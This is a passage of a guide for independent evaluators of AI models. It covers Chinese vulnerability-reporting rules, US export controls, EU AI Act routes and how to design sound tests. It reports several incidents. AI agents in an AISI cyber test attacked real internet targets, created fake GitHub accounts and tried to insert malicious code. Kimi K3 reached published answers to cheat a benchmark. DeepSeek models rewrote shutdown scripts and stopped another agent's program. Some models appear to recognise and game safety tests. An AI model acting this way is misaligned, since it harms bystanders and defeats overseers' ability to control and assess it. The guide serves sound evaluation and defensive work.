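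Researchers cannot avoid these rules by reporting through a Chinese platform. On 10 November 2026, 18 such platforms signed a code of conduct organized by MIIT's own vulnerability platform, according to Yicai's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026). The code covers their registration and user management, and every stage from collecting a report to publishing it.

### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

Log4j is a free component that keeps records of what other software does, and in 2021 a huge number of products contained it. Chen Zhoujun, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, found that attackers could exploit it to control computers remotely. On 24 November he emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains Log4j. The flaw became public on 9 December. Global Times' *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch* recounts that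 the platform run by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) first received a warning that day, from a different organization. MIIT then suspended its partnership with Alibaba Cloud on sharing cyber threat information for six months.

Chen had reported the flaw to the software's maker, Apache, as security researchers everywhere recommend. The ban on sending information abroad allows reports to the maker. The two-day deadline applies only to makers, and Duan and Xie list reports to the state by other people under "encouraged activities". In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) infer that researchers must also report vulnerabilities they find in other companies' code, which would explain why MIIT punished Alibaba Cloud. They also describe the duty as covering products that a company merely uses. Another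 explanation is that MIIT expected more of an official partner than the rules require of everyone. This fits the penalty better, because Alibaba Cloud lost its partnership and apparently paid no fine.

The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. The *South China Morning Post*'s *Apache Log4j bug* relied on another Chinese newspaper's account, MIIT published no statement, and Alibaba, which owned the *Post*, did not comment. Under either explanation, a Chinese laboratory that works with foreign evaluators could follow the text of the rules exactly and still lose official favour for telling MIIT late.

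### Whether unsafe behaviour counts as a vulnerability

Zhipu would almost certainly have to file the takeover vulnerability. It is less clear whether it would have to file the 40 harmful answers, because no attacker has broken into anything. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, argues that failures such as adversarial prompts look like vulnerabilities but don't meet the definition used by CVE, the standard international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it has an interest in a narrow definition, and a definition in an American-backed catalogue does not bind a Chinese ministry.

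Some flaws fall between the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page, and the model may then send the user's files to the attacker. The model's behaviour is the cause, but the result is ordinary data theft. A Chinese official could reasonably call the flaw a vulnerability in a network product.

China is also building institutions for AI vulnerabilities. In July 2026 the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD) launched an alliance to govern how people find, report, handle and disclose them. ITBear's *启明星辰成人工智能安全漏洞治理联盟首批成员 共筑AI安全生态* (2026) reports that members must promise to follow the alliance's rules at every stage. On 22 September a national database of AI security vulnerabilities named its first technical support companies, according to Sina's *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位* (2026). Both articles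 draw on publicity from Venustech, a security company in the alliance, and neither defines an AI vulnerability.

The state seems to be handling harmful or false answers separately. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that will cover hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as well as data leaks. The boundary may not be fixed, so a team with someone in China should handle jailbreaks and prompt injections as if the 2021 rules applied. Those rules probably don't cover a plain count of harmful answers.

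### Where a report to a Chinese developer travels

A foreign finder should assume that the Chinese state will receive any vulnerability report within about two days. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the developer files the vulnerability with MIIT, which shares it with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response centre. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partners can see the reports. Those partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and Topsec, a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso connect to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

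The Ministry of State Security also runs CNNVD, the database behind the new AI alliance. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 security companies that supply it with at least 1,955 software vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical.

Membership lists prove that intelligence officers can see the reports, but not that they use them in attacks. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, says outright that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. Microsoft called a rise in attacks through previously unknown vulnerabilities a "likely" result of the 2021 rules, though Cary and Del Rosso concede that Microsoft had less than a year of data. More direct evidence comes from 2017 and 2018, when the security firm Recorded Future found that the ministry had delayed listing important vulnerabilities and that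 someone had altered details of past entries.

Mandatory reporting also creates a danger whatever China's intentions. Katie Moussouris, who helped establish bug bounty programmes, told The Record that a government's collection of unpatched vulnerabilities is a target for thieves. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities to the authorities within 24 hours, but only those that attackers are already exploiting.

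The risk for the British group depends on what else the flaw affects. If the takeover vulnerability is in an open-source component that Western companies also use, a report to Zhipu could give Chinese intelligence a way into those companies' systems before they have a fix. The group should tell the component's maintainers no later than it tells Zhipu. It can report the 40 harmful answers with much less caution, because anyone in the Chinese government can download the model and ask it the same questions.

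### Sending a report to a company on the Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to organizations the department considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that Zhipu is on the list. The list doesn't forbid all contact with the company. An American who downloads Zhipu's weights, for example, exports nothing to it. A 2026 House Homeland Security Committee report cites assessments of Zhipu's newest open-weight model by an American AI developer and by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the same Commerce Department.

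Sending a report back is harder. The Export Administration Regulations cover "technology" as well as goods, and define it as information necessary for, among other things, developing, producing, using or repairing an item. Zhipu's entry requires a licence for everything subject to the regulations, including technology that an American could send to most other Chinese companies without one. The statement that a model complied with 40 of 500 requests would hardly help anyone build or repair it. A working patch, or a detailed explanation of how to retrain the model, is much closer to the definition.

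Under section 734.7, the regulations don't apply to published information, meaning technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, for example from a public website. The Californian can therefore send Zhipu a link to a public report. The exemption doesn't cover a private warning sent before publication.

Section 734.8 may help a university with that warning. It exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, provided they have accepted no restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. Researchers who promise a developer that they will publish only with its approval could therefore lose the exemption. The exemption is weakest for details the team doesn't intend to publish, such as a working attack, but Zhipu's engineers may need those details to reproduce the vulnerability.

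The regulations have a provision on vulnerability disclosure, but it exempts communications with the people responsible for a repair only from the special controls on technology for intrusion software. The rest of the regulations still cover those communications, so the licence requirement for a listed company may still apply. The treatment of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, suggests that it does. After adding Huawei to the list in 2019, the Commerce Department issued a temporary authorization that let people tell the company about vulnerabilities in its products, and in 2020 it replaced this with a narrower permanent one. Neither authorization would have been necessary if such reports were already exempt from the licence requirement, and neither covers Zhipu.

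The Californian should therefore get advice from the university's export control office before sending anything beyond the text intended for publication. Having a British colleague forward the rest would not avoid the regulations, because they also apply to American technology re-exported from another country. They mostly don't cover findings that the British members made themselves without American technology.

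Zhipu reports vulnerabilities to Western software makers. Z.ai Security's public disclosure ledger, *披露账本*, records 2,436 vulnerabilities in other people's software, of which 53 are public. Its front page shows six recent entries, including flaws in Linux and Apple's Safari browser, and five of them have CNNVD numbers. It isn't clear from the numbers whether CNNVD learned of the flaws before or after the makers did. An American maker that wants to discuss a fix with Zhipu faces the same export question as the Californian. Such restrictions may discourage reporting more generally. Cary and Del Rosso cite earlier Atlantic Council research that found a significant drop in vulnerability reports from certain Chinese firms after the United States put them on the Entity List.

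Treasury sanctions would be more severe. Just Security reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in 2026 to sanction Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. If the Treasury blocked a developer's property, Americans could generally no longer pay that developer for an API account. Just Security also proposes using existing Commerce Department powers to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models. An evaluator who may need to repeat a test should save a copy of the weights while that is lawful, and check the lists again before each new payment or report.

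### Retaliation against evaluators and their partners

Governments can also punish evaluators who have broken no law. TechInsights is a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out who made them, and its work on Huawei's products has embarrassed Huawei. On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry put TechInsights and other foreign organizations on its "unreliable entity list". The ministry accused the organizations of, among other things, military cooperation with Taiwan, hostile remarks about China and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. The listing barred TechInsights from trading with China or making new investments there, and barred people and organizations in China from dealing with it, including by sending it data.

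An AI evaluator under the same measure would lose its Chinese accounts, contractors and academic partners. It could still download open weights from a server outside China, so the listing would hinder tests of hosted services more than tests of open-weight models. A university with a Chinese campus or many Chinese students has far more to lose than a small nonprofit with neither, and its managers may object to a test that its researchers consider routine.

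Local staff can suffer more than the organization that employs them. In March 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. Mintz was not testing AI models, and counting harmful answers is much less sensitive than investigating companies. But the student in Shanghai can't escape the risk by closing an account, so the group should let her decide whether her name appears on the report and not treat silence as consent.

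The US government could also retaliate against foreign evaluators. On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the nonprofit that X had sued unsuccessfully. Ahmed was a permanent US resident, and within days a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. None of the five had been punished for testing an AI model. But a foreign evaluator whose report criticizes how an American chatbot handles hate speech or election claims does similar work, and should consider the risk of retaliation before planning a career or a conference trip in the United States.

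### Chinese evaluators of American models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's regional rules often leave Chinese evaluators with less access to American models than Western evaluators have to Chinese ones. Anthropic's rule depends on ownership, so a Chinese testing company could not gain access to Claude by opening an office in Singapore. Both developers give access to people they would probably consider much less qualified to find a flaw than the evaluators they exclude.

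Chinese organizations test foreign models anyway. In July 2026 the data company Dongbi and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published an assessment of 38 Chinese and foreign models, both open and closed. They used 313 high-risk questions about science and technology, according to 沈 (2026) in *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布*. Direct requests succeeded 7.6% of the time. When the testers disguised a request as part of a harmless scenario and added examples, the rate rose to 53.8%, and 21 of the models refused fewer than half of these requests. 沈 doesn't explain how the testers got access to the closed foreign models.

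A Chinese group's simplest lawful option is to test American open-weight models, such as those OpenAI released in 2025, but this leaves the developer's hosted products untested. The group can also design the questions and ask an independent foreign partner to run them, if the developer's terms allow testing on the group's behalf. Some users in China buy access through resellers or hide their location, which breaks the developer's terms. Results obtained through a reseller are also less reliable, because the reseller could secretly substitute a cheaper model.

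Evaluators who use hidden accounts can also be mistaken for people trying to copy a model. The House committee says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Automated safety questions from a disguised Chinese account could easily look like such harvesting. This gives OpenAI and Anthropic good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't give a few named Chinese academics access with a cap on requests. Western evaluators may soon need similar exceptions, since the committee also cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

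### What the EU offers outsiders

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, so an evaluator whose report the developer has ignored can send it to the representative. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

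The Act gives outsiders no right to test a model, but developers can sign a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, including versions with fewer safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as following the developer's disclosure policy. That policy normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These promises are better than most of the safe harbours that American companies offer, though the developer still chooses which evaluators to admit.

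OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025 included none of the major Chinese developers. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the AI Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so, which need not include giving outsiders access.

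Evaluators who can't get access to a model can still try to get the regulator to act. Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Outsiders have no right to trigger an alert, but they can send the panel their evidence. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model itself or through appointed experts, and require access to the model through an API or to its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

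For the British group, this route suits the harmful answers better than the takeover vulnerability, which needs a quick repair more than a regulatory inquiry. The panel is unlikely to act on a rate of 40 in 500 unless the group can show what harm the answers would do. If Zhipu has no European assets, the Commission may struggle to collect a fine, but it can restrict the model's sale in the EU. That would give European companies that build products on the model their own reasons to ask Zhipu for a repair.

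## Running tests that harm no one and give sound results

A test can comply with every contract and law and still hurt people who have nothing to do with the model. The British group's 500 requests carry little of this risk, because the model only writes text, which stays on the group's computers. The risk is much greater when evaluators test a model as an agent, which means giving it tools to run commands, open files or use websites and leaving it to work alone for hours. Evaluators can't avoid such tests, because developers sell their models for this kind of work.

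### An attack on strangers during a government test

In July 2026 AISI, the British government institute, gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. It ran the exercise 122 times, on two such networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of those runs and took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

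In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It created false identities on GitHub to vouch for the change, but a maintainer rejected it. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), a suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

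The agents attacked real targets without breaking out of anything, because AISI had left internet access on to match what a human attacker would have. The developers had also let AISI switch off their filters because they trust it as a testing partner. Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions at all, but not that they attacked real targets under those conditions. AISI concedes much of this. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough. A mistake in the instructions for some runs also led agents to believe they couldn't solve the exercise by the permitted route, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. But agents also went outside the exercise in some runs with correct instructions, so better instructions alone would not have been enough.

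Evaluators can also believe they have cut off the internet when they haven't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. One outside partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An evaluator who had deleted the old transcripts could not have warned the owners of those systems.

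### Isolating, monitoring and notifying

After the July incident, AISI (2026) rightly adopted the standard that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An evaluator with open weights can meet it by running the model and all its tools on machines with no outside connection. A hosted model has to be reached through the developer's API, but the agent's tools can still run in a sealed environment while a separate program outside it exchanges messages with the API. The evaluator should install any software the agent needs in advance. Before the first run, the evaluator should also try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, rather than simply trust the configuration as Anthropic's partner presumably did.

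Evaluators can use simulations to study harmful conduct without real victims. When CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, it used a simulation in which agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. AISI later investigated the July incident by running Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the exercise.

Testers have to monitor a run while it is happening. The unauthorized actions began on Saturday 25 July, and AISI's security staff received the alert on Tuesday morning. They stopped every run within an hour, but the alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems, and no monitoring covered the test itself. A university group can't afford a security team like AISI's, but it can write a script that halts the run when an agent tries to contact an address outside a short approved list. It can also avoid leaving agents running over a weekend.

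AISI told GitHub before it told the public. The two organizations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users whom the model had contacted, and AISI approached other affected parties itself. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. This is a good order for independent evaluators to follow, though they have weaker incentives to do so. A government institute that admits to an attack on a stranger's project faces embarrassment, whereas a doctoral student may fear prosecution or the loss of a degree. The student should get legal advice quickly, but shouldn't wait for it before warning a maintainer who might approve malicious code. The student also shouldn't wait for a reply from the model's developer, because the people at risk haven't agreed to an embargo.

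Poor isolation also damages the results. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, and the usual formula for the margin of error gives a range of about 11% to 35%. But that formula assumes that runs don't influence each other, and here some did.

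### Whether Kimi K3 or its testers were at fault

Frontier Security, an American start-up, reported in August 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had cheated in a test of its defensive cybersecurity skills. According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the model found an internet connection that should not have been there and read the published answers instead of solving the task, but did not attack anyone.

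Frontier had built the test with Inspect, AISI's free software for evaluating models. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute that followed. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, conceded that the test environment had a leak but said that Kimi's use of it suggested weak internal guardrails. Frontier also believed that it had used the default settings for this kind of test. AISI replied that the tester's own choices had opened the connection. Inspect can create an isolated environment that restricts internet access, but users don't have to use one and can lift the restriction. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, AISI considers users responsible for how they configure the software. Frontier wants the software to apply the strictest isolation by default and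 loosen it only when users ask.

AISI is right that whoever runs a test is responsible for the connection. They have to know what the model can reach, and can't pass that duty to the makers of a free toolkit. Still, AISI's experience in July is a good argument for stricter defaults, since even its experts had left a risky setting in place for too long.

A tester's mistake doesn't excuse the model, and Frontier could be right that Kimi lacks restraint, but the evidence is weak. To show that Kimi has less restraint than its rivals, Frontier would need to put several models in the same leaky environment and count how many took the answers. The Next Web reports Frontier's own warning that any capable model with similar tools will look for such leaks, which suggests that the behaviour is common. The instructions also matter, because looking up an answer is much less worrying if they didn't prohibit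 outside help.

Frontier has a better argument about availability. AISI tested Mythos 5 in a configuration that the public can't buy, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it as Frontier did.

A score based on copied answers doesn't measure skill. Frontier recommends treating the environment as part of the test, which includes blocking all connections except those the task needs and checking what the model did as well as its final answer. Evaluators should describe that environment in the report, because people who retell the story will otherwise guess. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, places the whole test in the UK, perhaps because Inspect comes from there.

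### Establishing which model gave the answers

Evaluators who work without the developer's help have to find out which version of a model they are testing, and the model's name may not identify it. DeepSeek released one version of V4 Pro in April 2026 and another in August. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the August version substantially safer. A report that "V4 Pro" failed a safety test therefore doesn't much help a customer who doesn't know which version the evaluator used.

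Even a full version name can leave doubt about which model produced a result. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested a later DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017, through the public API. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) gives the dates of testing as 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek released that version on 17 October. Fangcun may simply have spent the first two weeks on the older V4 models with which it compared the new one. A date and version beside each result would show whether it did.

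Testing a model through another company's hosting service adds further uncertainty. Hosts can store a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, limit how much text it can read, or add their own instructions and filters. The customer may notice only slightly worse answers. When CAISI evaluated the April version of V4 Pro, it avoided this problem by running the weights itself on rented cloud hardware, with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It then reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, to rule out errors in its set-up.

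Outsiders can copy this check without permission if they can afford the hardware. It should catch serious errors, but a host could change how often a model refuses harmful requests without affecting its science score. For a safety test, it would be better to send a sample of the 500 requests to both the host and a copy of the original weights, and compare the refusals.

The harness also affects the score. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of repairing software, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It attributes the difference to its instructions to the model, its harness and its limit on how much text the model may process. V4 Pro scored 74% on that test, and CAISI's choices may account for some of the 26% it failed.

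### Two shutdown tests of DeepSeek's models

Service filters can change a safety result more than most differences between models do. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a test of whether the August version of V4 Pro would let someone shut it down. The model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without additional guardrails and in 12% with them. In October Fangcun had tested whether V4.1 Flash would disable shutdown software, varying the instructions instead of the filters.

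| Evaluator | Model version | Condition | Model prevented shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | Without guardrails | 40% |
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | With guardrails | 12% |
| Fangcun | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Warning that shutdown was imminent | 39% |
| Fangcun | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Explicit instruction to allow shutdown | 2% |

Both of Concordia's figures are correct, but they apply to different users. A company that uses the model through a guarded API should plan for 12%, and one that downloads the weights should plan for 40% unless it adds its own guardrails. DeepSeek seems to accept this distinction. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy DeepSeek published in December requires tests without guardrails before it releases the weights of its more capable models. An evaluator without DeepSeek's help could approximate Concordia's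 comparison by running the same test on the weights and on the hosted service. The difference would show the effect of the guardrails only if both ran the same version of the model.

Fangcun's result suggests that V4.1 Flash keeps working on its task unless someone tells it that it may stop, rather than being determined to survive. One explicit instruction nearly eliminated the behaviour, which is reassuring for operators who know to include it, though many won't know to. Instructions also didn't always work. In another of Fangcun's 34 evaluations, a long-running task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory after being told not to interfere with it.

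The 40% and the 39% don't confirm each other, because the two groups tested different models and counted different actions. Fangcun also used the public API, which presumably had DeepSeek's filters on, so the closest of Concordia's conditions is the one that gave 12%. That comparison doesn't prove that Flash is three times worse than Pro. Someone would have to run the same test on both models and publish the number of trials, because a rate of 39% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 trials and 3 points with 1,000.

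The groups also had different relationships with DeepSeek. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia's work, but they agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. However, Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Fangcun helped Tencent, a competitor of DeepSeek, test its Hy4 model before release. There is no sign that this affected the results, but readers should know about it.

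Despite these differences, both groups found that the newer model was safer than its predecessors but still had important gaps. When Concordia AI tested V4 Pro with jailbreaks that it adapted to the model's responses, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk. FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle. The paid evaluator was at least as critical of the safeguards as the outside evaluators were.

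### When the model recognizes the test

Both groups warned that the models often seemed to recognize that they were being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Concordia saw this frequently on the shutdown-resistance benchmark. The figures of 40% and 12% may therefore describe how V4 Pro behaves when it suspects a test, which could differ from how it behaves in ordinary use.

Evaluation awareness is fairly new in Chinese models. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu a test, originally developed by Anthropic, that places a model in a fictional scenario threatening its goals or its continued operation. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from near zero to almost the level of American models. Claude 4.5 Opus, an American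 model, scored nearly 80% on Neo Research's measure. Neo Research attributed the rise to a broader improvement in the Chinese models' abilities, so the rise will probably continue.

Evaluators usually look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. V4 Pro, for example, wrote that its scenario was probably fictional. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often a model recognizes a test, because it can do so without writing about it. Outsiders can do this counting better with open-weight models, whose reasoning they can read in full, than with hosted models whose developers show only a summary.

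A model that notices a test may behave better, but it can also behave worse, because it may think that nobody will get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. July's events support this advice, because the maintainers whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive were real.

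Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in AISI's follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If two organizations with privileged access can't settle this, a university group shouldn't claim that a clean result proves a model safe. The group can report how often the model mentioned a test and give results with and without those runs. It can also make the scenario more like ordinary work and see whether the rate changes.

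Making a test more realistic conflicts with the duty to isolate it. Sealed networks and invented people are clues that a model can use to recognize a test, and AISI left internet access on partly for realism. When the two aims conflict, the safety of bystanders has to come first, because they never agreed to take part and an evaluator can always publish a weaker conclusion.

### CAISI's comparisons with American models

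Most of these problems also arise in CAISI's two best-known reports on DeepSeek, which it produced under a presidential plan that directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. For the first, in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that distracted them from the user's task.

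The jailbreak finding is easier to interpret than the "12 times" finding, because NIST gave both rates. "12 times" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company would react differently to each. Both findings also depend on whether the models ran with their developers' service filters. If the American models had filters and DeepSeek's didn't, the comparison would still help a company choosing between an American API and downloaded weights, but it would be weaker evidence about how carefully DeepSeek had trained its models.

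For the second report, in May 2026, CAISI tested the capabilities of V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had put it level with American models that were only two months old. The gap between V4 Pro and its rivals varied enormously from test to test:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
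| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

To combine such scores, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and calculates the model's chance of solving the task as

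p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results, then converted the abilities into ratings. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing). V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so Opus 4.6 should solve about three-quarters of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI later used a similar scale when it assessed Kimi K3 jointly with AISI.

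The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which fits V4 Pro badly. The model beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests but was far behind it in hacking. The "eight months" figure is therefore unsuitable for both a school that wants a mathematics tutor and a bank that worries about cyberattacks to plan around.

The result also depends on how CAISI weights the benchmarks. It counts five subject areas equally, but hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each among the nine it ran on V4 Pro. Those two benchmarks therefore carry 40% of the weight. PortBench, one of two software tests, carries another 10%, so half of the weight falls on the three tests where V4 Pro did worst against Opus 4.6. The trend behind the eight-month estimate draws on 16 benchmarks, so the exact shares there may differ. CAISI could defend its choice on the grounds that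 the best models now get nearly everything right in mathematics, so those tests are poor at telling them apart. But it should also publish the estimate under other reasonable weights.

#### Private test sets

CAISI has a strong reason to keep some tests private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and so raise a model's score without improving its ability. V4 Pro's weak results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are what one would expect if this had happened. They would look the same if the private tests simply covered skills that V4 Pro lacks. The hacking benchmark favours the second explanation, because CAISI drew its tasks from a university's teaching platform and V4 Pro still did poorly. (That score is partly an estimate, since CAISI ran only some of the tasks.)

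Outsiders can't inspect PortBench for broken tasks or for choices that happen to suit American models. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This is a valuable safeguard, and better than DeepSeek's reporting of benchmarks it had chosen itself, but readers have to take CAISI's word for it unless there is a dated public record. The description of PortBench that CAISI plans to publish will help, though it can't reveal a broken task.

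An evaluator can keep the questions secret and still let others check them later. Before the test, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the full set, a short code that changes if anyone alters a question. It can let a trusted outsider inspect the questions while they are in use, then release them once it stops using them. The ARC-AGI-2 questions come from a separate foundation, so at least CAISI didn't write them.

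Private questions may also leak to some developers more than others. An evaluator who tests a hosted model through its API sends the questions to the company's servers, whereas DeepSeek receives nothing when CAISI runs the weights itself. A contract can forbid the company to train on what it receives, but the evaluator should state whether such a contract exists.

#### The choice of models for the cost comparison

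In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". Its evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. A customer could therefore save money by switching to that model, but the comparison doesn't show that American models in general are cheaper.

CAISI explained its choice better in 2026. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The rule is clear, but it disadvantages DeepSeek by removing most of the expensive American models before the comparison begins. The result therefore doesn't show how much a customer would save by using V4 Pro instead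 of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5.

CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved. This keeps the comparison clean, but it leaves out failed attempts, which customers also pay for. A model with low prices can therefore be expensive to use if it often fails. A chart of every model's total cost against its score would avoid the need to choose a single rival. The chart should give the date of the prices and, for open-weight models, what other hosts charge.

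### What a report must state

A published report should include enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the test, leaving out only what is too dangerous to print. The British group's report on Zhipu's model would need to cover the following points. The last two rows matter most if the group later compares Zhipu with a rival.

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Full version name, source and date of the download, and a digital fingerprint of the files |
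| Computer | Whose machines ran the model, at what precision and settings, and whether the group reproduced a published score |
| Safeguards | Which service filters were on, and any training that the group used to remove refusals |
| Instructions | The exact text that the model received before each request, its tools and limits, and anything the group told it not to do |
| Connections | What the model could reach, how the group monitored it, and whether it affected outsiders and when the group told them |
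| Requests | How the group chose the 500, with harmless samples, and what it is withholding and why |
| Scoring | What counted as compliance, whether people or software judged it, and how often judges disagreed |
| Counts | 40 of 500, with a margin of error of about 6% to 11%, plus any repeated or discarded runs |
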